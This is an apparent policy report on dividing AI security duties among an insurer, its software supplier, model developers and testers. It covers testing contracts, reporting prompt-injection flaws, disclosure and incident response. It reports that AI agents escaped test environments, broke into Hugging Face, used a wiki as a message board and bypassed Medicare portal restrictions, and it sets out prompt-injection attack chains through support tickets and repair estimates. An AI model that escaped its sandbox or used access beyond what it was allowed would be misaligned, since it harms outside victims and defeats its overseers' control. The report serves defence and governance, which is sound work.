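| Stopping | Name a person on each side who can stop the test alone, and set an alarm for unexpected connections | Tester | Trigger the alarm and time the stop |
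| Notification | Set deadlines for telling the commissioner and any outsider affected | Whoever discovers the incident | Rehearse with a contact list |
| Notification | Keep the configuration and transcripts of every run | Tester | Reconstruct an old run picked at random |

Testing contracts can easily omit the record of past runs. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* points out that ordinary contracts define targets, credentials and stop conditions but assume that the environment works as both parties believe. It recommends that each test leave a "receipt" so that customers can find out, months later, whether a faulty configuration affected their tests. With such receipts, Anthropic might have found its January incident in July.

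The deadline for warning affected outsiders should be short, perhaps 24 hours. Anthropic took three days from finding its incidents to contacting those affected. The contract should also let the tester warn an affected outsider without first asking its client. Irregular published its report after its customers' announcements, out of respect for their processes. That may be reasonable for a public report, but an organisation whose passwords have been stolen should be warned without waiting for four companies to agree on their wording.

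Real attackers use the internet, so a test isolated from it may understate what a model can do. Lahav and the UK institute both defend controlled access for that reason. The insurer can mostly avoid this problem because its assistant can reach only the insurer's systems and the model's API. The test copy therefore needs no wider access, and the testers can run their own tools outside it.

### Who pays the tester

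Irregular's customers are the companies whose models it tests. Ynetnews' *Meet the gatekeepers of AI* describes how Irregular's founders won the makers of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as clients, and one of its investors has praised the "unprecedented access" that comes from working inside the laboratories. This access improves the tests, but a tester whose findings annoy a developer risks losing one of very few possible customers.

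Nothing in these incidents shows that payment influenced a result, and a tester with no commercial tie can also make mistakes, as the UK institute did. Payment is more likely to affect what a tester agrees not to examine and what it does not disclose afterwards.

Other arrangements have their own weaknesses. Gray Swan, whose injection benchmark appeared earlier, says that it funds its public assessments itself and controls the conclusions. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that in the latest round, attackers with 15 different attacks compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 per cent of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3 per cent. Gray Swan also develops tests jointly with Nvidia, so its willingness to publish such a poor result for a partner is mildly reassuring, though this is only one case.

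As an outside investigator of Anthropic's incidents, METR has unusually broad access. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* reports that METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks and both sides must agree to extend it, so Anthropic could decline to continue if METR found something embarrassing near the end.

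A public institute needn't worry about losing a customer, but it still depends on developers to supply their models, and the public may not learn the terms. In May 2026 the US Commerce Department announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft would hand over new models for security tests before deployment. ARY News' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that the page announcing this disappeared within a week.

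The insurer should judge a tester's independence by asking who pays, who chose the scope, who can publish the findings and who can end the work early. It should commission the whole-system test itself, because the software firm has an interest in a narrow one. The fee shouldn't depend on the result. The insurer's project manager wants to launch on time, so the security chief should choose the tester and receive the full report directly.

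### Researchers without a contract

Unlike a contractor, a researcher who tries a prompt injection on her own initiative has no written permission to attack the assistant, even if she uses her own insurance policy and reports what she finds. The insurer, the software firm, the cloud supplier and the model developer could each object. They might close her account or sue her for breaching their terms, and a prosecutor might regard the test as unauthorised access to a computer.

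*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow disclosure rules, or take other legal action against them, and not to suspend their accounts for the research. The promise about accounts may matter more from day to day, because an automated filter can lock researchers out long before a lawyer reviews their work.

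In the United States, the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors in 2022 not to charge good-faith security research under the main computer crime statute. This policy doesn't stop companies from suing researchers, and it has no force in other countries. It also may not cover a tester who shows that a model gives dangerous advice but finds no security flaw in the usual sense.

Many companies run bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws and usually promise not to sue those who follow the rules. The rules determine whether a jailbreak or an injection counts as a flaw, so researchers need to read them before starting. Other programmes, such as Anthropic's verification programme for Mythos, are open only to testers the company has approved. After the summer's incidents, OpenAI said it would review how it agrees the scope of tests with outside testers and how it handles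 their requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. Neither Anthropic's programme nor OpenAI's review helps researchers without such an arrangement, such as a graduate student who notices something odd in her insurer's assistant.

The insurer can fill part of this gap cheaply by publishing a policy that names the assistant, offers dummy accounts and promises not to sue researchers or to close a real policyholder's account. If researchers see another person's claim, the policy should tell them to stop, keep no copy and report it at once. The insurer also has to get the software firm, the cloud supplier and the developer to agree, because it can give up only its own right to object.

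Such a policy cannot protect a researcher whose test reaches someone it doesn't cover. If she uses an agent to probe the assistant and the agent enters another company's server, the insurer's permission does not extend to that server. Four large developers and a specialist contractor failed to prevent this in 2026, and a researcher working alone lacks their monitoring and lawyers.

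## Handling flaws and attacks that cross from one party to another

Suppose a researcher finds that hidden text in a repair estimate can make an insurer's assistant change a policyholder's phone number. She writes to the insurer because its name is on the website. The insurer forwards her message to the software firm, which replies that the model misbehaved. The model developer replies that the firm gave the model a tool for changing records and left out a confirmation step. Both replies are true, but a month later nobody has fixed the flaw.

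CoSAI describes a similar cycle, in which the model provider blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames its tenant and the application team blames the model's limits. It suggests asking which layers' controls failed and who has to repair each one. This is better than asking whose fault it was, because several controls can fail in the same incident, as three did in EchoLeak. But finding the answer can take days, and somebody has to stop the damage in the meantime.

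### Six steps and their owners

The insurer can use the same six steps for a researcher's report and for an attack in progress. During an attack, the first two steps may overlap and take only minutes.

| Step | Owner in the insurer's case | Finished when |
|---|---|---|
| Establish who can see what | Insurer's security chief, who leads the response | Each company has listed the logs it holds and stopped deleting them |
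| Contain | Whoever holds the switch: the insurer for the database account, the firm for the harness, the developer for the hosted model | A test call fails |
| Route | Insurer's security chief | A named person at the company that can change the failed part has accepted the problem |
| Notify those exposed | The insurer for its policyholders; each supplier for its other customers | A person has acknowledged the warning |
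| Fix | The accountable party for the failed component | Someone else has repeated the attack without success |
| Record | Insurer's security chief, with material from each supplier | There is one timeline, which marks where the companies' accounts conflict |

The company that receives a report should stay responsible for it until a named person at another company accepts it, so forwarding an email isn't enough. If the firm and the developer both refuse the report, it should go back to the insurer's security chief, who can at least have the tool removed.

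The insurer shouldn't wait for the parties to agree on who is to blame before containing the attack. Within minutes, it can withdraw the assistant's permission to change contact details and still let it answer questions. A complete shutdown is safer if nobody knows how far the attack has spread, but it leaves policyholders waiting on the telephone.

Shutting down a compromised server hastily can destroy evidence. Whoever takes it offline should keep a copy of its storage, because the attacker's files may show who else is affected. Those people should be warned without waiting for the repair, since a policyholder who knows about the flaw can check her telephone number even if the fix is three weeks away.

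### Reports that nobody accepts

In April 2026, an executive at a security company complained that AI vendors were turning away its researchers. According to Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI*, the company had spent six to eight months finding flaws that let outsiders steal data, exploit AI browsers or plant false memories in AI systems. The vendors "almost universally" replied that the flaws were not their problem. They accepted responsibility for securing the model, but classed prompt injection, website flaws, browser security and user error as out of scope.

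A security company has a commercial interest in presenting AI products as badly protected. The complaint also names no vendor and describes no specific flaw, so nobody else can judge whether the refusals were reasonable.

The phrase "almost universally" doesn't fit the better-documented cases. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, Amazon changed how its assistant displayed links, and OpenAI closed the ShadowLeak flaw within about two months of the report. All three cases involved prompt injection, but the researchers could show that private data would leave the product, which makes a report hard to dismiss. Successful reports are also more likely to become public than rejected ones, so these cases are no basis for estimating how often vendors refuse.

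Vendors can reasonably refuse some reports of flaws. A model developer can't repair another company's browser or promise that its model will never follow a malicious instruction. If it paid for every instruction that fooled the model, it would receive thousands of reports with no specific fault to fix.

A bug bounty's scope defines which reports a company will pay for. A company can decline to pay for a report and still have a duty to fix the flaw or pass the report to someone who can. When it refuses a report, it should therefore state whether it is only declining to pay or also denying responsibility for the flaw.

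If companies define the scope of their programmes by component, such as "the model and its API", a flaw that runs through a browser, a model and a mail account may fall outside every programme. A scope defined by effect, such as "any way for an outsider to read another customer's data", would cover that flaw wherever it began, though the company would have to sort through more reports, including some about other firms' products. The insurer can adopt such a scope without offering money, since the researcher in the example mainly needs someone to read her message.

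The executive proposes adapting the cloud responsibility model to divide duties separately for finished AI applications, platforms and infrastructure. This would help with simple cases. But AI browsers and tool integrations count as platforms, for which vendors have to provide isolation and permissions and customers have to vet the extensions they install. If a malicious web page makes a properly vetted extension leak data, the vendor and customer could still argue about which of them was at fault.

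### When a protocol leaves the checks to others

Some flaws arise in a design that many companies share, such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools. A server offers tools, such as support ticket search, and a client inside the harness calls them. TecnoAndroid, an Italian technology site, reports that the MCP specification makes the client responsible for validation and recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call. The specification also states that the protocol cannot enforce either principle.

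Suppose a researcher finds twenty MCP clients that run any command in a configuration file without asking for approval. She can report the flaw to each client's developers, or she can ask the protocol's maintainers for a change that would protect all twenty. The second option looks better because it would also protect clients whose developers never read security reports, and because small integrators tend to copy whatever the standard makes easy.

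The maintainers could fairly reply that the behaviour is expected. Many tools are ordinary programs started by a command, and a user who installs one wants it to run. The danger depends on who can alter the configuration, which the protocol can't detect. A standard also can't force a client's author to add a confirmation window, and a stricter version could break tools that people use safely.

Even if the protocol is behaving as designed, someone still has to protect users. Each client's author should be accountable for the check, because the author can add it and can see where the command came from. Maintainers who publish ready-made code for building clients can also do a lot by making that code ask for confirmation by default. If they decline, they should at least warn integrators plainly that the check is missing.

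The companies at either end of the connection may not accept the duty. According to TecnoAndroid, Atlassian, which makes software for tracking work, treats the use of MCP clients with its products as the customer's choice. Customers do choose the client, but they can't see how it handles a command unless somebody tells them.

### Telling several developers at once

In ordinary software, researchers usually follow a practice called coordinated disclosure, in which they report a flaw privately, agree a publication date with the supplier and publish after the fix. If several suppliers share the faulty component, a body such as CERT/CC can pass the report to all of them and arrange a common date, so that the first supplier's announcement doesn't alert attackers to the same flaw in the others' products.

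AI flaws can need the same treatment, because a sentence that works as an attack on one developer's model may also work on another's. A researcher who tells only one developer leaves the other developers' customers exposed. Longpre and several of the researchers behind the safe-harbour proposal have since argued for a standard form for reporting AI flaws and a shared system for sending each report to every developer it might concern.

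Coordinated disclosure is a good idea, but parts of it are harder for language models than for ordinary software. A coordinator can find the users of a faulty library by checking version numbers, but has to have each model tested repeatedly to find out which ones follow a particular malicious instruction. The researcher reporting the flaw therefore has to state the number of attempts and successes, as well as the model versions and safeguards tested.

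Agreeing on a disclosure date is also harder, because a developer can block known attack text long before retraining addresses the underlying weakness. A coordinator could set one date for the block and a later one for publication. Old copies of open-weight models stay in use, so the public notice may have to describe the attack's effect and the precautions without including the attack text.

Sharing the report widely also increases the chance that it leaks. A coordinator could send it first to the developers whose models the researcher has tested, then to others as tests confirm that their models are affected.

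Coordination is easiest when the faulty part is conventional software with one maintainer. In July 2026, OpenAI found flaws in its copy of Artifactory, JFrog's program for storing software packages. It took the compromised installation offline on 5 July, told JFrog the next day, and later helped JFrog reproduce the flaws and check the patches. OpenAI could secure only its own installation, so other companies that ran Artifactory had to wait for JFrog's patches.

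OpenAI found the flaw because its own agents had used it. In September, the company promised a framework for reporting attacks by "escaped AI agents", according to MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026). Such reports need a faster channel than a researcher's finding, because the harm has already begun. The channel should also reach other developers, because one contractor's fault affected four developers in the testing incidents at Irregular.

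### A support ticket and three partial views

TecnoAndroid gives an example of an attack in which each company sees only a fragment. A coding agent reads a support ticket through an MCP server. The ticket contains malicious instructions, and the agent follows them by submitting a change to the company's code on GitHub, using the developer's access token.

| Party | What it sees | What it misses | What it can do |
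|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | The ticket and the agent's next action | Whether the company wants this change | Screen the ticket; block or hold the action |
| MCP server | A valid token asking for a ticket | What the agent does after reading it | Limit which tickets the token can open |
| GitHub | A developer submitting code with a valid token | The ticket that prompted the change | Enforce a review by a second person |

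In ordinary cloud computing, the same gaps cause less trouble. If a customer copies data from AWS to Salesforce, each supplier protects the data while it holds it, and the customer is responsible for the copying. With the coding agent, a stranger used the ticket to change the customer's code, but all of GitHub's information indicates that the customer's employee decided to make the change.

The harness is best placed to detect these attacks. Claude Code screens tool results before the model reads them, and in its automatic mode a classifier blocks actions that hostile text seems to have caused. OpenAI, Cursor and GitHub offer similar protections. But their interfaces and terms of use leave the responsibility with the user. This is hard to justify if the user can't see all the text the model receives, as with the GitHub assistant that IBM tested.

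GitHub can enforce a rule that protects the main version of the code, but without one it accepts a change made with a valid token. By default, the rule doesn't apply to administrators. If a company's senior developers are all administrators, their agents can therefore bypass the rule, and the company may wrongly believe it has a second check.

The developer's employer should lead the response, because it is the only party with a relationship to all the others. It should first revoke the token, the only thing that connects the three views. This also stops the developer's own work, because the token is hers. The employer then has to match the harness's record of the ticket with GitHub's record of the change. If the harness keeps its log only on the developer's laptop and someone wipes the laptop, the employer may have a malicious change under her name and no evidence that an agent made it.

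A separate, short-lived identity for the agent would avoid much of this, but it has gaps. When an agent with its own Entra identity acts on behalf of a user, Microsoft still attributes risky activity to the user, and an access policy aimed at the agent doesn't cover the request. The employer should therefore test what its logs show in such cases before relying on them.

In one month, 60 per cent of the Claude Code and Claude Desktop agents in a group of monitored organisations contacted at least two outside suppliers, and 47 per cent contacted at least three. TecnoAndroid doesn't say who did the monitoring or how many agents it covered. If the figures are roughly typical, an employer can expect to need several companies to provide logs and revoke credentials at once. TecnoAndroid recommends keeping a list of each agent's credentials at each supplier and rehearsing how to cancel them all,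 which would also show which suppliers are slow to respond.

### Hugging Face, July 2026

Hugging Face hosts models and datasets for other developers. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, with some safeguards off. The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for material to help them complete their tasks. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report.

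| Date | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | During earlier work, an agent uses an improvised message board, and agents reach the internet without permission | One internal OpenAI team |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; responders trace the activity to a hacking evaluation but advise that it need not stop | OpenAI's responders |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken control of the package server, and take it offline | OpenAI's responders |
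| 7 July | Hacking evaluations resume | OpenAI |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again through another flaw | No response by OpenAI until 19 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face, which detects and ends the attack |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack | The public, but not who was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected OpenAI's data | Neither company knows of the connection |
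| 19 July | Another alert at OpenAI leads to an investigation | OpenAI |
| 20 July | The companies compare evidence; OpenAI tells Hugging Face that its models were probably responsible | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role | The public |

Hugging Face detected the attack and contained it on its own servers. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that containment took two days from detection. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face notified law enforcement of the intrusion before it knew who was responsible.

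Neither company could identify the attacker from its own evidence. OpenAI's responders had found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because it knew its attacker had taken them. While investigating, it had also seen the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside account. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI realised the two incidents were the same only when it asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials.

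Once the companies compared their evidence, attribution took less than a day. They had already been in touch on 17 July, when OpenAI thought it might be a victim. If Hugging Face's investigators had found the server's name by then, exchanging server names and accounts could have saved three days. The first step of the procedure should therefore include this exchange with every affected company, even one that seems to be only a bystander.

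OpenAI told Hugging Face about the connection the same day it discovered it, nine days after the break-in began. The longer delay was inside OpenAI, where the first security alert had come two weeks before the break-in.

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring, which examines the models' reasoning and actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Even if so, the alert wouldn't have helped much unless someone had acted on it. Responders let the evaluation continue after an even earlier alert on 27 June, and the leaders responsible for incident response didn't realise how significant the agents' message board was even after the server failed in July.

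OpenAI's new rule on stopping is therefore more promising. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, although it will sometimes stop harmless experiments. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers. It plans to specify who decides on warnings to outsiders "where appropriate", but its report sets no deadline for those warnings.

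Containment took longer than attribution. OpenAI blocked the evaluation on 20 July and reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family. On 29 July, it found and shut down another version. Even a developer with full control of its models can miss a copy if its inventory is incomplete.

The public record has gaps too. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies AI safety, for an independent analysis. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI limited them to events between 7 and 13 July. That period includes the attack but not the decision of 27 June or the response from 19 July onwards, which matter most for judging how OpenAI handled the incident. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office complains that OpenAI's answers to Congress did not name any government agency it had informed.

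Hugging Face published a notice before it had all the facts and corrected its account later. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the company first described access to limited internal data and said it was still assessing the effects on customers. It published a detailed account on 27 July, later changed the length of the attack and the description of the datasets, and on 30 July corrected which third parties had been involved. The corrections did little harm, and the company warned customers three days after the attack ended.

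### The Medicare portal, June to September 2026

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reviewed its earlier tests and found that an agent had also gained unauthorized access to an Australian government website. Services Australia, which runs the national health insurance scheme Medicare, has a portal where researchers look up aggregate statistics. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards, was using the portal to research medical spending. When it was denied some of the information, it bypassed the restriction and read non-public files.

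Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs most of the sequence from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. The dates are in Australian time.

| Date | What happened | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 am | The agent enters the portal | – |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | Up to 54 days |
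| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 29 days |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | The agency's security staff see the email | About 36 hours |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw and tell the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency | 4 days |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learn of the incident | 4 days |
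| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announces it | 5 days |

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives the delay before notification as 84 days, counted from 18 June US time to 10 September Australian time. In a single time zone, the delay was 83 days.

OpenAI was the first to detect the access, and because it found it in its own records, it could attribute it immediately. Services Australia had noticed nothing, and without OpenAI's review the government might never have found out. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese wanted the investigation to examine why the government's systems had not detected the access.

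The 29 days between OpenAI's discovery and its email are harder to defend. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI spent them "validating and investigating the facts". Some checking was necessary, since the review covered billions of runs and a false alarm would have wasted the agency's time. But OpenAI's email described a flaw that could be exploited without an account or password, so anyone else could have used it during those four weeks. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, says attackers usually exploit a flaw about 10 hours after it is detected, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. OpenAI could have sent a short warning in August and said it was still checking the details.

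OpenAI also chose a poor channel. It wrote to a mailbox for public reports of possible flaws and described the matter as a "security vulnerability". Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week earlier, so the company could reach someone senior. The public account doesn't show whether Altman knew about the incident when they met.

The agency was also slow to handle the email. Its staff checked the mailbox in a "daily sweep", but the email went unnoticed for a day and a half, and validation began after the weekend. They seem to have treated it as a report of a possible flaw, although the sender had written that a model had already read files on the server. Separate queues for flaws and break-ins would help if whoever checks the mailbox can tell them apart.

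OpenAI was still responsible for most of the delay. The national coordinator learned of the break-in about 92 days after it happened, and 83 of those days passed before the email arrived. If Services Australia had called the coordinator as soon as the email arrived, the delay would have been only about a tenth shorter.

Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, and said that the agent's visits to three other agencies' sites appeared to be normal. OpenAI found no evidence that its model had seen patient records. But neither side could be sure of that in June, and the delays would have been the same if the files had contained diagnoses.

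### Who should warn the victim

The two incidents had the same source, but the victim was in a very different position in each.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Who detected the break-in | Hugging Face, during the attack | OpenAI, up to 54 days later |
| Who attributed it | OpenAI, using evidence from both companies | OpenAI, from its own records |
| Attribution to notification | Same day | 29 days or slightly more |
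| Break-in to notification | 9 days | 83 days |
| Who first told the public | Hugging Face | The Australian government |

OpenAI was much faster with the victim that already knew about the attack, possibly because Hugging Face's announcement had made the matter urgent, while nobody outside OpenAI was asking about the Medicare portal. A victim that hasn't noticed an attack needs the warning more, because it can't protect itself until somebody tells it.

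A third case raised the same concern. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki and used it as a message board. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI but wouldn't say when it received it. Pat Ryan, a member of Congress, said that he and a colleague had asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack whether it knew of similar cases, and that the company had refused to answer.

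A company that discovers its own system has broken into someone else's should warn those affected within 24 hours, the same deadline suggested for tests that go wrong, even if a customer was running the system. The first message can be short. It should state which system was entered and when, what the sender knows and doesn't know, and whom to call. If the sender gets no reply within a few hours, or only an automatic one, it should telephone, and then try the national cyber agency.

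Companies may fear that an early report will be used against them. OpenAI found the Medicare incident through a review it had started itself, and public anger followed. If other developers respond by not looking for such incidents, fewer victims will learn of them. HeadTopics reports that Australia expects to give companies some protection from penalties when they report promptly, which seems sensible as long as companies that delay don't get it too.

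For now, whoever discovers a problem largely chooses whether to give such warnings. In November, Australia's government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the incident. One was that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" (Bot Mutiny, *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes*, 2026). The review itself created no new duty and set no start date (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026). The government didn't publish the review's findings, so other agencies can't learn from them how Services Australia missed the intrusion.

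The insurer might have to send or receive such a warning. Its assistant might damage a garage's booking system, or another company's agent might enter its claims database. It should therefore publish a security contact address that someone checks even at weekends, and keep telephone numbers for its suppliers that don't depend on one employee. It can test the address by having an outsider send a message on a Friday evening describing a made-up break-in, and timing how long the security chief takes to call back.

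## Fixing responsibility in contracts and law

The insurer's table lists the model developer as accountable for how well the model resists injected text, but the developer never signed the table and has probably never seen it. If the model fails, the insurer can't make the developer fix anything or pay for the damage unless a contract or law requires it.

The insurer doesn't have a contract with the developer either. The developer has a contract with the software firm, the firm with the insurer, and the insurer with each policyholder, so a duty has to appear in every contract to pass along the chain. Attaching the table to a purchase order may achieve nothing. The Services Agreement that OpenAI published in May 2025 voids any terms in a customer's purchase order and gives no rights to anyone outside the agreement. The firm would have to get the table into the order form, which takes precedence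 over the rest of the agreement.

### What two developers' terms leave with the customer

OpenAI replaced that agreement on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes in companies' terms. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* quotes the same exclusion of indirect losses from the new version, and its automated summary gives the same cap on liability. The exceptions may have changed, so buyers should check the current text. The table compares the 2025 agreement and OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, with Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and *Service Specific Terms*.

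| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' actions | No specific clause; the customer is responsible for all activity under its account | The customer is responsible for what agents do, for supervising them and for payments they make |
| Warranty | None; the service comes "as is" | The service will match its documentation; otherwise "as is" |
| Outsiders' claims that the developer covers | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
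| Outsiders' claims that the customer covers | Those related to its inputs and data, or to use that breaks certain rules | Those related to its application, its content, or use that breaks the agreement |
| Cap on liability | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | The same, except after gross negligence or wilful misconduct |
| Indirect losses, such as lost profits | Excluded | Excluded, with exceptions that include OpenAI's breach of its own security measures |
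| Beta services | No indemnity; at most $1,000 | No indemnity and no liability |

An indemnity is a promise to cover what another party has to pay when an outsider sues it. Both developers give one for intellectual property, so if a publisher claims the model copied its text, the developer defends the customer. Neither gives one for a leaked medical letter or a diverted payment. Both sets of terms exempt indemnities from the cap on liability, which puts the customer at a disadvantage in a dispute about security. If a policyholder sues OpenAI over the assistant, the software firm may have to cover the whole claim, because it relates to the firm's application. If the policyholder sues the firm instead, and the model was at fault, the most the firm can usually recover is a year's fees.

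Anthropic's version is narrower but still broad. "Inputs" means whatever the customer or its users submit to the service. A repair estimate with hidden instructions is arguably an input, so the firm could have to defend Anthropic against a claim that arose from a fraudster's text.

ConductAtlas dates OpenAI's clause on agents to 30 September 2026. The clause covers OpenAI's own agents, called "dots", and related features, so it may not apply to an assistant that a firm builds through the API. That would help the firm little, because the 2025 agreement makes it responsible for everything users do through its application. The clause covers actions that agents take "on your behalf" but does not distinguish actions the customer asked for from those caused by an attacker's injected instructions. A customer could argue that an agent obeying a stranger's email was not acting on the customer's behalf.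 OpenAI could reply that the customer chose the agent's access and had a duty to set limits and review its actions.

### Following one loss through the contracts

Suppose the software firm paid the developer $60,000 for the model over the past year, and the insurer paid the firm $400,000. The insurer's contract with the firm also caps liability at 12 months' fees and makes the firm responsible for its suppliers. A leak then costs the insurer $2 million in investigation, notices and compensation.

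| Cause of the leak | Insurer bears | Firm bears | Developer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm forgot to check who owns each claim | $1.6 million | $400,000 | Nothing |
| Intruders broke into the developer's hosted service | $1.6 million | $340,000 | $60,000 |

In the second case, the developer pays 3 per cent of the loss even though it alone could have prevented the leak. It might pay even less, because Anthropic's exclusion of indirect losses could rule out some of the costs before the cap applies. OpenAI's 2025 agreement allows claims for indirect losses after a breach of its security measures but keeps them under the same cap.

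The developer has a reasonable defence. It charged $60,000, doesn't know what data the insurer sends, and couldn't offer that price if each customer might cost it millions. The firm and the insurer can respond by reducing the possible loss, buying insurance or paying more for a higher cap. A separate cap for security failures, say three or five times the annual fees, is easier to negotiate than unlimited liability. With a cap of five times fees, the developer would bear $300,000 and the firm $100,000.

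### Clauses the integrator and the operator need

OpenAI's security requirements for its own suppliers are a useful model for other buyers. The middle columns below compare its *Supplier Security Measures* (2025) with its promises to business customers in its published security measures and 2025 agreement.

| Subject | What OpenAI requires of suppliers | What OpenAI promises customers | What the insurer could require of the software firm |
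|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | Advance notice of any material change that could affect the security of its data | Notice if an update materially reduces what the service does | 30 days' notice of a new model, tool or supplier; developers' notices passed on within one working day |
| Logs | Audit logs on request | No general right to OpenAI's own logs | Model version, tool calls and approvals, kept for a year and delivered within 24 hours of a request |
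| Testing | A yearly outside penetration test; serious flaws fixed within 60 days, or an explanation | A yearly test, with a summary on request | The right to test the whole assistant before launch and after each major change |
| Incident notice | Within 48 hours of learning of an actual or suspected incident | Notice of personal data breaches | Within 24 hours, including suspected incidents and those at suppliers |
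| Investigation | Details for legal notices; some costs repaid if the supplier broke these rules | No specific promise | Preserved evidence, a named engineer and help in getting the developer's records |

OpenAI's terms for suppliers and its terms for customers don't have to match. A company with a few hundred suppliers can inspect some of them, but a developer can't let every customer inspect its offices. However, OpenAI evidently thinks a supplier can report a suspected incident within 48 hours, so it isn't unreasonable for a customer to ask the same of OpenAI.

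The integrator should ask the developer for the same five things, but a small integrator will probably have to accept the developer's standard terms. It should then promise the insurer only what it can deliver. It can promise to use a fixed model version, run daily checks and report any shift it detects, but not to give 30 days' notice of a change the developer makes overnight.

The wording on changes needs care. OpenAI may not have to give notice of a new version that follows injected instructions more often, because that version doesn't reduce what the service can do. If OpenAI materially weakens its security measures, the customer has five business days from the update to leave, and the clause doesn't require OpenAI to notify the customer. Anthropic can designate a model as "covered", which lets it keep and review the inputs and outputs even if it had agreed with the customer to store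 nothing. If a firm switches the assistant to such a model, Anthropic could keep the medical letters, so the insurer should have to agree first.

Testing rights matter because the tester's ordinary work may break the developer's rules. The 2025 OpenAI agreement forbids customers from bypassing safety measures, which is what a tester hired to attack the assistant tries to do. A customer that breaks this rule loses its protection against claims for indirect losses. The firm should therefore get written permission that names the accounts, dates and methods.

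Notice periods add up along a chain. If the developer takes 48 hours to tell the firm and the firm takes another 48 to tell the insurer, policyholders go uninformed for four days. The firm can ask the developer to copy the insurer's security contact on incident notices, which would remove the second delay.

A contract should also cover what happens when a supplier turns off the service. Both developers may suspend a customer to stop an attack, and Anthropic accepts no liability for the consequences. That power is useful, but the insurer needs enough staff to answer the telephones without the assistant.

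### What the AI Act requires of each party

Contracts can't remove duties that the law imposes. The EU's AI Act applies to providers that place systems or models on the EU market, wherever those providers are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Act's main security duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of certain regulated products.

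The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties. The transparency duties in Article 50 still applied from 2 August 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a note by the law firm COBALT.

| Article | Who has the duty | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Provider of a high-risk system | Make it resist attacks, including poisoned data and inputs designed to mislead the model | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
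| 25 | Parties that alter or rebrand a high-risk system, and component suppliers | Take on the provider's duties, or help the provider meet them | The same dates |
| 26 | Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the instructions, assign competent supervisors, monitor, keep logs for at least six months and report serious incidents | The same dates |
| 50 | Provider of a chatbot | Make sure people know they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
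| 53 | Provider of a general-purpose model | Give companies that build on it documents on its capabilities and limits | 2 August 2025 |
| 55 | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Test it against attacks, protect the model and its infrastructure, and report serious incidents | 2 August 2025 |

Article 15 doesn't mention prompt injection, although an injected instruction fits its description of an input designed to make the model err. The duty belongs to the provider of the complete system, so the provider can't meet it by showing that the model's developer tested the model.

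Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers to give integrators documents that explain how the model works and what it can't do, but these don't have to include prompt injection test results. Developers of the most capable models also have to document their adversarial testing for the EU's AI Office, but the Office doesn't have to share that information with customers. An integrator that wants test results still has to ask for them in a contract.

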